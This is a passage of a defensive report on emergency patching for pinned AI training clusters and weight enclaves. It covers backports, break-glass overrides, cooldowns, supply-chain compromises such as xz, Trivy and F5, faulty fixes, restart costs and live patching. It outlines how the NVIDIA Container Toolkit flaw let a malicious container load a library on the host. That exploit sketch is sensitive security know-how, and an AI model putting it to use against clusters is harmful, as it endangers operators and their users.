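Suppose the fix for the container runtime changes 40 lines, and the developers ship it in a release six versions ahead of the pinned one. Each release changes 1,500 lines, and both reviewers read every line at 300 lines an hour. These numbers are invented but plausible, and they give the following reading times.

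| What the operators install | New or changed lines | Hours per reviewer | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest release | 9,000 | 30 | It brings in every other change since the pinned version, and possibly new dependencies |
| A vendor's backport | 200 | 0.7 | The vendor may add other fixes, and must support the pinned version |
| Their own patch | 60 | 0.2 | Staff must adapt the fix correctly and maintain it |

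A reviewer can read 2,400 lines in eight hours. That is enough time to review an upgrade of one release, at 1,500 lines, but not an upgrade of two, at 3,000. Operators who keep their pins fairly current in quiet periods therefore have more choices in an emergency. Operators can also reduce the amount of code to review by upgrading to the oldest release that contains the fix, if the developers have published it in more than one.

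Version numbers don't reliably show how much has changed. By convention, a change in the last number means a small, compatible correction, and a change in the first means that existing programs may stop working. Tanaka and colleagues cite two studies of Maven, the main registry for Java packages, which found incompatible changes in releases labelled as minor updates or patches. The reviewers therefore need to compare the source code whatever the version number.

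A backport is the natural choice for a pinned cluster, if someone makes one. The estimate of 200 lines holds only if the cluster was already running that vendor's edition. If the operators had pinned the original developers' edition, switching to the vendor's would also bring in all the vendor's earlier modifications. After a backport, a vulnerability scanner that checks only version numbers may keep reporting the flaw, because the program still has its old number.

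Operators who write their own patch have the fewest lines to review, but those lines need careful review because the official fix may rely on functions that the old version lacks, and nobody outside the cluster will test the adapted code. Staff must reapply the patch whenever they rebuild the package, until the cluster moves to a release that includes the fix. They usually have no source code to patch for firmware and other closed-source software. But operators pinned to PHP versions older than 8.2 had no official fix for PHP2Shell, so without a vendor's backport, patching the source may have been their only way to close the hole and keep the old version.

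Teams that rely on a vendor's images also have to wait for the vendor to release them. In May 2026, Linux kernel flaws nicknamed copy.fail and DirtyFrag, which let an ordinary program gain full control of a machine, caused repeated rounds of patching. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), a bulletin dated 13 May, listed kernel updates for Amazon Linux that already fixed DirtyFrag. Bottlerocket images with the same fix were due by 19 May. Customers of HyperPod, Amazon's service for AI training clusters, would be able to patch by 20 May and had to start the update themselves. A team that could build its own Amazon Linux image from the new kernel package could start patching up to a week before one that needed a ready-made image.

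The original copy.fail flaw already had a fix in Bottlerocket by then, so some operators would have had to run two urgent updates close together. The second review should be easier if the reviewers compare the new kernel with the one they just approved. A third flaw, Fragnesia, needed no fix on Amazon Linux, because that system does not include the affected kernel module.

### Lightwell and certified backports

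In 2026 Red Hat and IBM announced Lightwell, a service that supplies security fixes for open-source software, including backports for old or pinned versions. One of its two parts, Lightwell Network, is a growing library of fixes where customers can get signed programs, their source code and software bills of materials. The other, Lightwell Clearinghouse, also lets customers report a flaw in a particular version under embargo, which keeps the details private for a time, and receive a certified fix for that version. The fix later goes back to the open-source project.

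This comes close to what a pinned cluster needs. The programs come with their source code, so reviewers can see exactly what the backport changes and the build engineer can recompile it. Red Hat expects most customers to feed the files straight into their development tools, but a pinned cluster would still have to bring them in through the intake area.

The embargo has drawbacks for a site that expects attention from intelligence services. To get a fix, the operators have to tell an outside company which flawed version they run. An embargoed fix has also had almost no soak, because few people have had a chance to notice problems with it. Anyone who obtains the patched source before the public announcement can compare it with the old source and work out where the flaw is. PHP's developers complained about this when Chainguard released its fixed images early. An embargoed backport may still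 be much safer than running the flawed version, but it deserves at least as careful a review as a public one.

Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Lightwell at Red Hat, writes that a certified fix within 24 hours is of little use to a company that takes six to nine months to install it. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of the service. He advises customers to begin with the Network while they automate their tests, approvals and rollbacks, and to take up the Clearinghouse once they can deploy a fix within hours. On this view, anyone who needs more than a couple of weeks to put a patch into production should repair that process first. By that standard the 20-day routine timetable is too slow, although much of its delay is deliberate.

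### Break-glass deployment at Google

Some organisations have an override that lets staff bypass the normal checks altogether. Engineers call it break-glass, after the pane in front of a fire alarm, because it is quick to use and everyone can see afterwards that it was used.

Google runs jobs on its internal clusters with a system called Borg. Normally, an engineer other than the author must approve each code change, and a locked-down build system compiles the result. When somebody tries to start a job for a service, Borg's central controller checks the job against that service's security policy. Only a job that passes receives the cryptographic certificate it uses to identify itself to other services. The check applies even if the person starting the job is authorized to run that service.

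In an emergency, a developer can set a flag that overrides this check and run unreviewed code. The developer has to give a justification, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Another check, which runs at least once a day, looks for jobs that started this way and might still be running. Google calls the procedure a last resort. It last updated this account in May 2024, and in November 2025 it was still presenting Binary Authorization as its way of verifying where code comes from.

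The override exists mainly to restore a failed service quickly, and it also lets engineers start jobs if the checking system breaks. Those are good reasons at a company whose users notice every outage, but the design is too permissive for a weight enclave. A dishonest engineer with permission to run the service could start a program that copies the weights, and the notification might arrive after the copying had begun. In an enclave, the second person needs to approve the code before it runs. The justification, the snapshot and the automatic notices are worth adopting.

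Google's account also shows that its review can be weaker for outside code. When staff import changes from outside developers, they check that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but they often don't have the same review controls for every change those developers made. This weakness matters more for emergency patches than for Google's own code, because most urgent fixes on an AI cluster would come from outside. The fast track's line-by-line review is therefore stricter than the import check Google describes.

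Google sells a similar control to its cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, customers override the policy by adding a label to a job's specification. The service logs the override even if the image would have passed anyway, and customers can set an alert for each override. The logs and alerts let managers see when a team has started using the emergency route out of habit.

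### Skipping the update waves in Bottlerocket

Bottlerocket offers a narrower override, which leaves the software's checks in place and removes only the delay between groups of machines. Its updates normally roll out in waves. Bottlerocket's *FAQ* explains that each node generates a random number when it first starts, and that number determines when the node will see a new update. Two identical machines that check for an update on the same day can therefore get different results.

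An operator can make a node update immediately by turning on *ignore-waves*, which is off by default. A second setting, *version-lock*, pins the node to one release. The Bottlerocket instructions for locking nodes to a release use both settings, so that a node moves straight to the named version. This is convenient for emergency rollouts in a pinned cluster because operators can change the pin and bypass the staged rollout in one operation.

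Applying the setting everywhere at once would also remove the chance to catch a bad image on the first few machines. It would be safer to use it on about 1% of the nodes, wait an hour or two, and then extend it to the rest. Skipping the waves doesn't help until the image exists, as the DirtyFrag case showed. AWS publishes feature releases of Bottlerocket every six to eight weeks and security fixes as needed, at a pace that depends on the flaw's severity.

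### Deadlines on the European grid

A fast procedure is of little use if a busy team can put off starting it. The European Grid Infrastructure (EGI) links research computing centres run by many different institutions. Its central security team can't install patches on their machines, so it sets deadlines instead. Under EGI's published procedure for critical flaws, a site has seven calendar days from the advisory to upgrade the software or apply a mitigation, if either is available. Where it can, the central team updates its monitoring to detect the vulnerable version. A site that misses the deadline gets a ticket and three more working days. If it misses that deadline too, the security officer suspends it, and it has to request recertification to return.

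If the ticket goes out promptly and there are no public holidays, suspension comes 10 to 12 days after the advisory. A site on the routine timetable would have only just started fixing its first nodes by day 12, so it would need either a faster process or a mitigation. According to an EGI work instruction, sites that show good intentions usually avoid a penalty even if they fall behind the formal schedule.

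EGI sets separate targets for producing fixes and installing them. According to slides from EGI (2019), its vulnerability group aims to resolve critical flaws within one day and less serious ones within six weeks, four months or a year, depending on the risk. Separating the targets is sensible because a computing site can't install a fix until it has been written.

A cluster with a single owner has no outside body to suspend it, but its operators could build a similar penalty into the job scheduler. After the deadline, the scheduler would stop sending new work to nodes still running the vulnerable version. Researchers waiting for those nodes would have a reason to support the update instead of asking for another week.

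### Package cooldowns as a small-scale version

Ordinary software projects use a simpler version of this arrangement. In tools such as Dependabot, a waiting period, usually called a cooldown, serves as the soak period, and an exemption for security fixes serves as the fast track. This version doesn't require a second approver and often involves no detailed review.

Tools differ in how they recognise a security fix. Dependabot handles security updates separately from ordinary ones, while Renovate by default drops the waiting period for updates that respond to a vulnerability alert. Package managers such as pnpm and Yarn let users list packages that may skip the waiting period. This is cruder, because a listed package skips it for every release, including those that fix nothing urgent.

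Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular repositories and found that 135, or about 9%, had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. They could identify a motive in 92 cases. Security played a part in 83 of them, and in 43 of those the project was responding to a warning from a tool that checks configuration files. Many projects seem to have accepted a tool's suggestion without deciding for themselves how much delay they wanted.

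The settings were mostly simple. Dependabot lets projects choose different delays for major, minor and patch releases, but each of these options appeared in fewer than 10% of the 251 configurations. Where projects set them, the median delay was 21 days for major releases, seven for minor ones and three for patches. Some projects later removed the separate delays and kept one general delay. Others raised their general delay from three or four days to seven, and none lowered it.

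Only five configurations listed packages that could skip the cooldown. One reason was to get fixes for cryptographic and other security-critical libraries quickly. Other projects exempted packages written by their own organisation, or a component that was blocking their automated tests. These lists may be rare because Dependabot already exempts security updates from the cooldown. However, five cases from early adopters are too few to show much about what projects need.

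Mistakes in the settings had two opposite effects. One project had written *default* where the tool expected *default-days*, so its intended four-day wait had no effect. Two others had set a cooldown on a type of package that Dependabot did not yet support, which stopped the tool from running, and the maintainers had to remove the setting until support arrived. A cluster's operators could make either mistake with a more elaborate system, so they should regularly test that routine releases wait and urgent ones get through.

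After the study period, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot's ordinary version updates and left security updates immediate. Projects can change the delay or switch it off. Tanaka and colleagues caution that their study does not show that either three or seven days is the best delay.

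## How the exception can admit a poisoned or faulty fix

A fast-tracked release skips the soak period and gets only a hurried review and a shortened test, done by people who know that attackers may already be exploiting the flaw it is meant to fix. No other route into the cluster is designed with so little waiting and scrutiny. An attacker therefore gains a lot by making a malicious release look urgent, or by having one ready when a real emergency occurs.

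Urgent fixes can also do harm even if no attacker has tampered with them. Developers write them quickly, and some fix only part of the vulnerability or break something else.

### An urgent fix from a breached vendor

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of appliances and software that direct traffic to servers and control who can log in to them. On 15 October 2025, F5 disclosed that a state-backed intruder had stolen some of the BIG-IP source code and details of undisclosed flaws. SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) reported that F5 had detected the breach on 9 August and that the intruder had kept access for a long time. F5 released fixes with the announcement. Customers could either leave flaws in place that the intruder now knew about, or rush to install software from a company whose network the intruder had recently been inside.

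CISA's Emergency Directive 26-01 ordered federal civilian agencies to install F5's updates by 22 October on the main products and by 31 October on other F5 devices. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025), a bulletin from the emergency team of France's research network, reproduces the order. CISA also told agencies to check the files against MD5 checksums that F5 had published. Researchers have known for about twenty years how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. Even with a stronger hash, the check would have passed if the intruder had altered the software before F5 calculated the checksum, because a match only shows that the file is the one F5 released.

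Trust in the fix therefore rested on F5's own systems. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief wrote that the company had no evidence of changes to its source code or its build and release pipelines. Two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, had reviewed that finding and agreed. This is reassuring, though a skilled intruder with long-term access might leave little evidence.

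F5 had also changed the keys it uses to sign its software. According to F5's *Bug ID 2083217* (2025), a device running an older version could not install the new release with signature checking on. The workaround was to switch the check off, install the release and switch the check back on. Returning to an older version required the same steps. A US military hardening rule, reproduced in Tenable's *DISA STIG F5 BIG IP TMOS NDM v1r2*, requires the check to be on. Some customers therefore had to disable their automatic protection against altered software when they had most reason to want it. F5 strongly recommended verifying the files by hand.

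Intake staff at a pinned cluster could do that on a separate machine, after confirming the new key with a contact they already knew at F5. The change of key would not affect most nodes, because they trust only the operators' own signature. If an appliance checks the vendor's signature itself, operators would still need to switch that check off for the installation. They should make switching it back on a required step, with an alarm if it stays off for more than an hour.

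CISA let agencies update a device on their regular schedule, rather than sooner, if administrators could reach it only from a separate management network, through a hardened intermediate machine called a jump box. This is a good use of isolation because the extra days leave time for a proper review.

Rejecting the fix altogether would have been a mistake. The flaws F5 announced on 15 October included CVE-2025-53521, which F5 classed as a denial-of-service flaw, meaning that an attacker could only disrupt the device. New Zealand NCSC's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) warned on 30 March that attackers could also use it to run their own code, and were reportedly doing so. CISA had added it to the KEV catalogue a few days earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). By then,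 operators who had rejected the October release out of suspicion were exposed to a flaw under attack.

### The pressure to adopt xz 5.6.1

The xz project maintains a compression library that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for over two years and became a maintainer. In February 2024 Tan released version 5.6.0 with a hidden backdoor. On several major distributions, it would have let the attacker run commands through the remote-login service without logging in.

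*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records two rounds of pressure. In 2022, accounts with no known history complained about the original maintainer's slowness until he shared control with Tan. In 2024, the pressure shifted to the Linux distributions. Tan began emailing a Fedora developer three days after the release. On 25 March, an account called Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, which contained an updated backdoor, and more unknown accounts supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later.

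Tan (2024) then turned to Ubuntu, calling the new version a "bugfix only release" in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)* and warning that the old one could break build scripts and tests. The old version did cause error messages, but some of them came from the backdoor. The attacker used a fault in one malicious release as a reason to install the next. Only the attacker had a real deadline, because developers of another Linux component had just merged a change that would have cut the backdoor off from the login service.

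Developer Andres Freund found the backdoor and privately alerted Debian on 28 March. Debian's changelog shows that the security team reverted to version 5.4.5 that afternoon, about two hours after Tan's message to Ubuntu.

Tan's request would not have qualified for this cluster's exception, because it named no security flaw. Other attackers may make a more convincing claim. Fortune (2024) reported a similar attempt on the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. The senders wanted an update to "address any critical vulnerabilities", but that wording doesn't identify a flaw either. In an alert about such attempts, the foundation lists a false sense of urgency as a warning sign, especially if it pushes a maintainer to review less thoroughly or bypass a control.

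Operators can protect themselves by confirming every advisory through a second channel. They need an identifier and a technical description of the flaw from someone other than the person asking for the update, such as a national agency or a security team they already know. It also helps if nobody outside the organisation can start an exception, even by asking repeatedly.

The xz case also exposed a weakness in source review. Tan hid the malicious code in binary test files, which nobody could read as source. The script that inserted it into the library was in the release archive but not in the project's source repository. Release archives often contain such extra files, so its presence wasn't suspicious in itself. Reviewers who read only the repository would have missed the script, and a build engineer who compiled the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Compiling from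 the repository would have left the script out, and Arch Linux switched to that method on 28 March. Fast-track reviewers and the build engineer should therefore both work from the repository, and someone should account for every file that appears only in the archive.

### The poisoned Trivy scanner

Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner, which searches container images and other software for known flaws. A cluster's reviewers might well use it to examine incoming updates. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers stole an access token in late February. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.

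They also redirected nearly all the version labels of *trivy-action*, a component that runs Trivy during automated builds. A project that had used the same label for years would then have received malicious code. The malware collected passwords and keys and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

The European Commission was among the victims. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used Trivy to steal a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account on 19 March. The Commission had received the malicious version through its normal update channels. Its first alerts came five days after the theft. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a service that hosted websites for up to 71 clients. Hartman (2026), writing for SANS, also lists Mercor, a company that supplies training data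 to AI laboratories, as a victim of the wider campaign.

This attack led to another on the AI library LiteLLM. LiteLLM's developers scanned their builds with Trivy, which exposed a token that the attackers used to publish poisoned LiteLLM releases on 24 March. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, counted more than 119,000 downloads. It gives the time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours 32 minutes, while LiteLLM (2026) gives it as about 40 minutes. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image pins its dependencies, according to a company statement relayed in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026).

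A security scanner's list of known flaws needs frequent updates, but the scanner program doesn't, so it needs no exemption from the soak period. Operators can pin the program by hash, like any other software, because a version label can later point to different code. They can also run it on a machine with no signing keys or network connection. Even there, a malicious scanner could still report that a bad package was clean, so a clean scan shouldn't replace any of the human review.

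Aqua's commercial edition of Trivy works much like a pinned system. It deliberately lags behind the open-source edition, each new version goes through a security review, and Aqua builds it on separate systems. Aqua says the malicious release never entered the commercial edition.

The attackers got back in on 22 March and published images numbered 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub, a public library of container images. Anyone hurrying to replace 0.69.4 could easily have mistaken one of them for the fix. According to a message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list, the new images had no matching releases on GitHub, so comparing the two sites would have revealed the problem. The safe versions were the older 0.69.2 and 0.69.3. The fast track should therefore let operators return to an earlier approved version without a new review, as long as they check which known flaws that would bring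 back.

The poisoned releases described so far stayed undetected for very different lengths of time:

| Poisoned release | Time until removal or public warning | Caught before the fast track signs at hour 27? | Caught by a seven-day soak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Trivy 0.69.4, 2026 | 3 hours 20 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| torchtriton, 2022 | 5 days | No | Yes |
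| xz 5.6.1, 2024 | 20 days | No | No |
| xz 5.6.0, 2024 | 34 days | No | No |

In these cases, dropping the soak made a difference only for torchtriton. Four well-known attacks are a poor guide to how often each kind happens, but the timings suggest an easy precaution: staff should check for warnings again just before they sign. The fast track copies the files at hours 3 to 5, and the public registry may withdraw a release soon afterwards without affecting the cluster's copy.

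### Honest fixes that fail

Faulty fixes are much more common than poisoned ones. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that about 7% of security fixes left the vulnerability partly open and about 5% caused other problems. At those rates, a cluster that makes 20 exceptions a year can expect one or two incomplete fixes and one that breaks something. The estimates are old and cover security fixes in general. Fixes written during active attacks may well be worse, as the run of Log4j releases in December 2021 suggests.

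Linux kernel developers handle security bugs under stricter procedures than other bugs, but they still release incomplete fixes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) analysed 2,626 of them.

Operators who patch old pinned source code themselves may ask an AI model to write the change. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested models on difficult flaws, with guidance that was partly wrong. On average, only 26% of the patches removed the flaw without adding a security problem or an incorrect change. Adapting a published fix to an older version should be easier, but the result is still a good reason to give a model's patch the same two reviewers as anyone else's.

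A faulty release can also damage the update process. F5 shipped BIG-IP 21.0.0 shortly after its emergency, and *Bug ID 2144513* (2025) records that a device running this version could not install any BIG-IP release while signature checking was on. This would have blocked both the next urgent fix and a return to the previous version. The fast track's shortened test would have caught the fault because it includes going back to the old image.

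Incomplete fixes are harder to catch. Running the published exploit against the new image shows only that this one exploit fails, so testers should try variations if they have time. Operators can leave any compensating control in place for a few weeks after installing the fix, in case the fix needs correcting.

### What the safeguards miss

| Safeguard | What it is good at stopping | What can still get through |
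|---|---|---|
| Confirming the advisory through a second channel | Invented or vague claims of urgency | A real advisory with a poisoned file |
| Reviewing the difference | Unexplained scripts, dependencies and network addresses | Code in binary files; subtle mistakes |
| Rebuilding from the repository | Changes made only to the release files | Malicious code in the source itself |
| A small first group of nodes | Crashes and failed jobs | Incomplete fixes; a backdoor that stays quiet |
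| Automatic expiry | Exceptions that nobody remembers to close | Harm done before the expiry date |
| Full review afterwards | Problems that hurried reviewers overlooked | Theft that happens before the review ends |
| A cap on open exceptions | Gradual overuse of the fast track | A malicious release among the few it allows |

The F5 case shows the limit of a second channel. *Confirmed compromise of F5 network*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised organisations to follow F5's guidance and install the latest updates. This was good evidence that the emergency was real but no evidence that a particular file was clean, because the NCSC was relying on F5 for the software like everyone else.

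The gap before the full review matters most in a weight enclave, where a backdoor could do permanent damage in a day, but the enclave can often wait for the review. For a flaw like the kernel bug discussed earlier, enclave nodes have 14 days to install the fix even after CISA lists it, while nodes that run unreviewed experiments have three. If the full review finishes by day 10, the enclave can meet its deadline without running code that skipped part of the process. By then, the other nodes will have run the fix for a week, a much longer trial than the usual hour or two on 1% of the machines.

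### When exceptions become routine

Besides setting the October deadlines, CISA's F5 directive required agencies to install every later update from F5's download site within a week of its release, whether or not it fixed anything serious. CISA had a good reason, since an attacker with the source code could keep finding new flaws. But a cluster with a 20-day timetable could comply only by moving all software from F5, a vendor that a state had just breached, to a faster timetable indefinitely.

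Frequent exceptions also use up the reviewers' time. Suppose a cluster has four reviewers, who together work 160 hours a week. Each exception takes 16 hours for the urgent review (two people for eight hours) and another 64 for the full review (two people for four days). Two exceptions a week would leave no time for routine updates. With three a week, the urgent reviews would take 48 hours, leaving 112 hours, which isn't enough for two full reviews. After three months, about 16 fixes would be running without a full review. Their expiry dates would then start to pass, and the easiest response would be to extend them.

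Even when there is enough time, reviewers can approve a bad fix out of habit. After approving forty harmless fixes in a row, they have little reason to expect the next one to be malicious, and under two-person approval both can end up signing without checking carefully. Managers could test for this by occasionally adding a harmless but unexplained change to a practice release and seeing whether the reviewers question it.

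Narrow exceptions are easier to control than broad ones. The example in PyPI's instructions for skipping a waiting period covers one exact version of one package, for a single command. The exception ends with that command, whereas the exemption lists in pnpm and Yarn stay in force.

A cap works best if it counts open exceptions, meaning those whose full review is unfinished, because these overload the team. The limit needs some flexibility, because a cluster might need several fixes at once after a burst of KEV listings like the one in late October 2026. When a cluster reaches the cap, a senior manager should have to choose between moving reviewers off routine work, shutting down the affected service, and accepting one more exception in writing. If a cluster reaches its cap month after month, its pins are probably too old, and updating them would help more than raising the limit.

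## Installing the fix on machines that are running jobs

When the fast track puts a fix in the offline mirror at hour 27, every node still runs the flawed version. Copying the new files to a node's disk may not help, because a running program keeps using the code it loaded when it started, and the kernel runs until the machine restarts. Heaton (2026), in *Linux fixed this server flaw on 11 October. Check your distribution has*, adds that a new container image can't fix a kernel flaw, because a container uses the kernel of the machine it runs on.

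Even a restart into a new node image can leave old software behind. Many AI servers contain a BlueField DPU, an Nvidia network card with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) points out that reinstalling the server does not change the software on the card. Operators should count a node as fixed only after checking which versions it is running, including on any DPU.

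### Rolling replacement

Operators usually install a fix that needs a restart by rolling replacement, taking out a few nodes at a time while the others keep working. Each batch goes through five steps:

1. The scheduler stops sending new work to the nodes.
2. The nodes drain, which means they finish the work they already have.
3. They restart into the new image.
4. Automated tests check the accelerators, network and storage, and confirm the new version.
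5. The scheduler starts sending work again.

This suits inference servers, which run finished models to answer requests. Most requests end within minutes, and other servers can take the new ones. Suppose 400 nodes serve a model, operators replace 20 at a time, and each batch takes 45 minutes. The rollout takes 15 hours, well within the 45 hours that remain, and the service never loses more than 5% of its capacity. If each copy of the model spans several nodes, a batch should contain whole copies, because one missing node disables the copy it belongs to.

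Draining takes much longer on a cluster that runs long batch jobs. The status log of ARCHER2 (2026), a British supercomputer, records three rolling restarts of all compute nodes between June and early September, lasting about 27, 89 and 96 hours. The 89-hour restart applied critical security fixes and also covered the login nodes. It would have missed a three-day deadline even if review had taken no time, although users were told to expect only slightly longer queues. Operators can shorten the wait by holding back any job that would run past a chosen hour. Purdue University's Anvil cluster does this before planned outages, according to ACCESS's *System and Infrastructure Status News* (2026), which covers US research computing.

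Synchronous training is harder to interrupt. The accelerators each process part of the data, combine their results and begin the next step together, so one missing node can stop the whole run. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving nodes recompute only the work that a failed node lost. This helps with an occasional failure, but operators have to install a kernel fix on every node.

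### What a forced restart costs

The cost of a restart, in accelerator-hours, is

*C* = *N* × (*L* + *R* + *W*)

where *N* is the number of accelerators, *L* is the work lost since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's full state), *R* is the time to reboot and test the nodes, and *W* is the warm-up time before training returns to full speed. The last three are in hours.

In a hypothetical run on 16,384 accelerators in 2,048 nodes, with a checkpoint every hour, a stop at a random moment loses 30 minutes of work on average. Rebooting and testing take 25 minutes, and warm-up takes 20. The interruption therefore uses up 16,384 × 1.25 = 20,480 accelerator-hours, which cost $51,200 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. If staff save a checkpoint just before stopping the run, they lose almost no work, and the total falls to about 12,288 accelerator-hours, or $30,720.

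Rolling replacement would use more accelerator time here than restarting the whole run at once. With enough patched spare nodes, staff could swap the nodes in 20 batches without waiting for reboots, but the run would still need 20 warm-ups. Those would use about 109,000 accelerator-hours, nearly nine times as many as one planned stop.

A single restart skips the gradual rollout that might catch a bad image, so staff should first try the image on spare nodes or nodes doing other work. They also need patched spares for the restart, because the run waits for its slowest node. If a few nodes fail to come back and replacing them takes two hours, the run loses another 32,768 accelerator-hours.

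Now suppose the next planned stop is 14 days away.

| | Restart at once | Wait for the planned stop |
|---|---|---|
| Extra accelerator-hours | 12,288 | About 0 |
| Extra cost | $30,720 | About $0 |
| Further exposure to the flaw | Hours | 14 days |

Waiting to install the fix wastes almost no computing time, because the run would stop that day anyway, but the risk of theft in the meantime can easily outweigh that saving. If stolen weights would cost the laboratory $1 billion, restarting at once is cheaper whenever it lowers the chance of a theft by more than about 1 in 33,000. For a $100 million loss, the threshold is about 1 in 3,300. The risk is very likely above either threshold if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the nodes run unreviewed code. It could be lower in an enclave that runs only reviewed software.

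Operators may be able to avoid choosing between the two dates by installing the fix when a hardware failure halts the run. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A failure that halts the run already causes the lost work and the warm-up, so installing the fix then adds only the 25-minute reboot, or about 6,800 accelerator-hours. Staff can have the image ready for the first such stop and set a firm deadline for installing it in case none comes.

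### Patching a running kernel

Live patching corrects the kernel without restarting it. On Linux, most kernel functions begin with a few bytes that the compiler reserves for tracing tools. Staff load a module containing a corrected version of the faulty function, and the kernel uses the reserved bytes to redirect calls from the old version to the new one. The kernel switches each task to the new code separately, when the task is not in the middle of a function that the patch replaces.

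Live patching works well for a small correction to a function's logic, such as adding a missing check. It can't safely change the layout of data already in memory, because the rest of the kernel still uses the old layout. It also can't rerun startup code that has already finished, and it may be unable to replace a function that some task never leaves.

Each live patch also fits only one kernel build. Red Hat (2026) made one for the copy.fail flaw that works only on a particular build of its version 9.6 kernel. A single patch can cover every node in a pinned cluster, but operators depend on the vendor still supporting the build they chose. They also have to review and sign the patch like any other fix, because it runs with the kernel's full privileges.

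Live patches can arrive later than ordinary ones. Red Hat (2026) published live patches for two other kernel builds on 12 May, 13 days after copy.fail was disclosed. By 6 May, EGI SVG's *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026), an advisory from the European grid's vulnerability group, reported that patched kernels seemed to be available for all relevant distributions. A site running one of those two builds would have waited at least six days longer for a live patch than for a patched kernel that needed a reboot.

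Updating a GPU driver usually requires at least restarting the jobs. Nvidia's driver combines kernel modules with libraries that programs load, and their versions have to match. Staff can't replace the modules while any program is using the GPU, and Linux vendors' live patches generally cover only the vendors' own kernels. Firmware updates are more disruptive, because most devices load new firmware only when they reset or lose power.

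Changing a setting as a compensating control may also disrupt jobs. One of the workarounds in EGI's advisory required a reboot, so it saved no computing time. In June 2026, the University of California, Riverside responded to a vulnerability by limiting how processes on its cluster could inspect one another. UCR HPCC's *User alerts for HPCC's computing resources* (2026) warned that some parallel jobs could fail as a result, because their processes copied data directly from each other's memory.

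### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

CVE-2025-23266 was a critical flaw in software found on most GPU clusters, and operators could fix it without rebooting. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to a machine's GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, by the security company that discovered the flaw, explains how a malicious container could take over the host:

1. As a container starts, the toolkit runs a small program called a hook on the host, with full privileges.
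2. The hook accepts environment variables from the container image, so whoever built the image controls them.
3. One of these variables, *LD_PRELOAD*, makes a program load an extra library when it starts.
4. The hook works from the container's own file system, so it can load a malicious library that the attacker put in the image.

The attacker needed only that library and a three-line build file. On a shared machine, they could then steal or alter other customers' data and models.

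Nvidia published its bulletin on 15 July 2025, and toolkit version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw. Many clusters install the toolkit through Nvidia's GPU Operator. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* gives 25.3.1 as the Operator's fixed version, while Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected. Wiz's instructions for adding the fixed toolkit are for versions before 25.3.1, so TechRepublic is probably right. Administrators can avoid relying on either source by checking the version of the toolkit itself.

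Operators who could not upgrade could switch off the *enable-cuda-compat* hook by setting *disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook* to true. The hook helps containers built for a newer CUDA run on an older driver, so a cluster with an old pinned driver would need to test its jobs without it. Red Hat concluded in *CVE-2025-23266* that no available mitigation met its standards for usability and stability.

Red Hat also rated the flaw Important rather than Critical, because an attacker must already be able to run a container. Wiz advised operators to patch hosts that run untrusted or public images first, whether or not those hosts are exposed to the internet. For a cluster where researchers or AI agents submit containers, Wiz's advice is more useful than Red Hat's rating.

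Because the hook runs only when a container starts, operators can replace the toolkit while a long training run continues in its existing container. Every container that starts afterwards uses the fixed version.

### How quickly clusters patched in 2026

Even so, some GPU clouds had not installed this fix a year later. Nanos and colleagues, who rank GPU cloud providers for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. At several providers, their test escaped its container and gained full control of the surrounding virtual machine. They did not try to escape the virtual machine, which still separated them from the physical host. On one shared cluster, the software was more than two years out of date.

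Only a few of the providers had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Some could patch faster when pressed, and one fixed a serious vulnerability within a week of hearing about it. The sample covers companies that lent SemiAnalysis a cluster, so it may miss some of the worst providers.

Supercomputing centres responded faster to copy.fail. The first two dates below come from UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*.

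| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April | Kernel developers commit the fix |
| 29 April | Public disclosure; a working exploit follows within 24 hours |
| 30 April | Three Norwegian supercomputers close, install the fix and reopen |
| 11 May | The Czech national grid reports that it has updated and restarted all the servers it manages |
| 13 May | EGI's deadline for sites to patch, mitigate or switch off |

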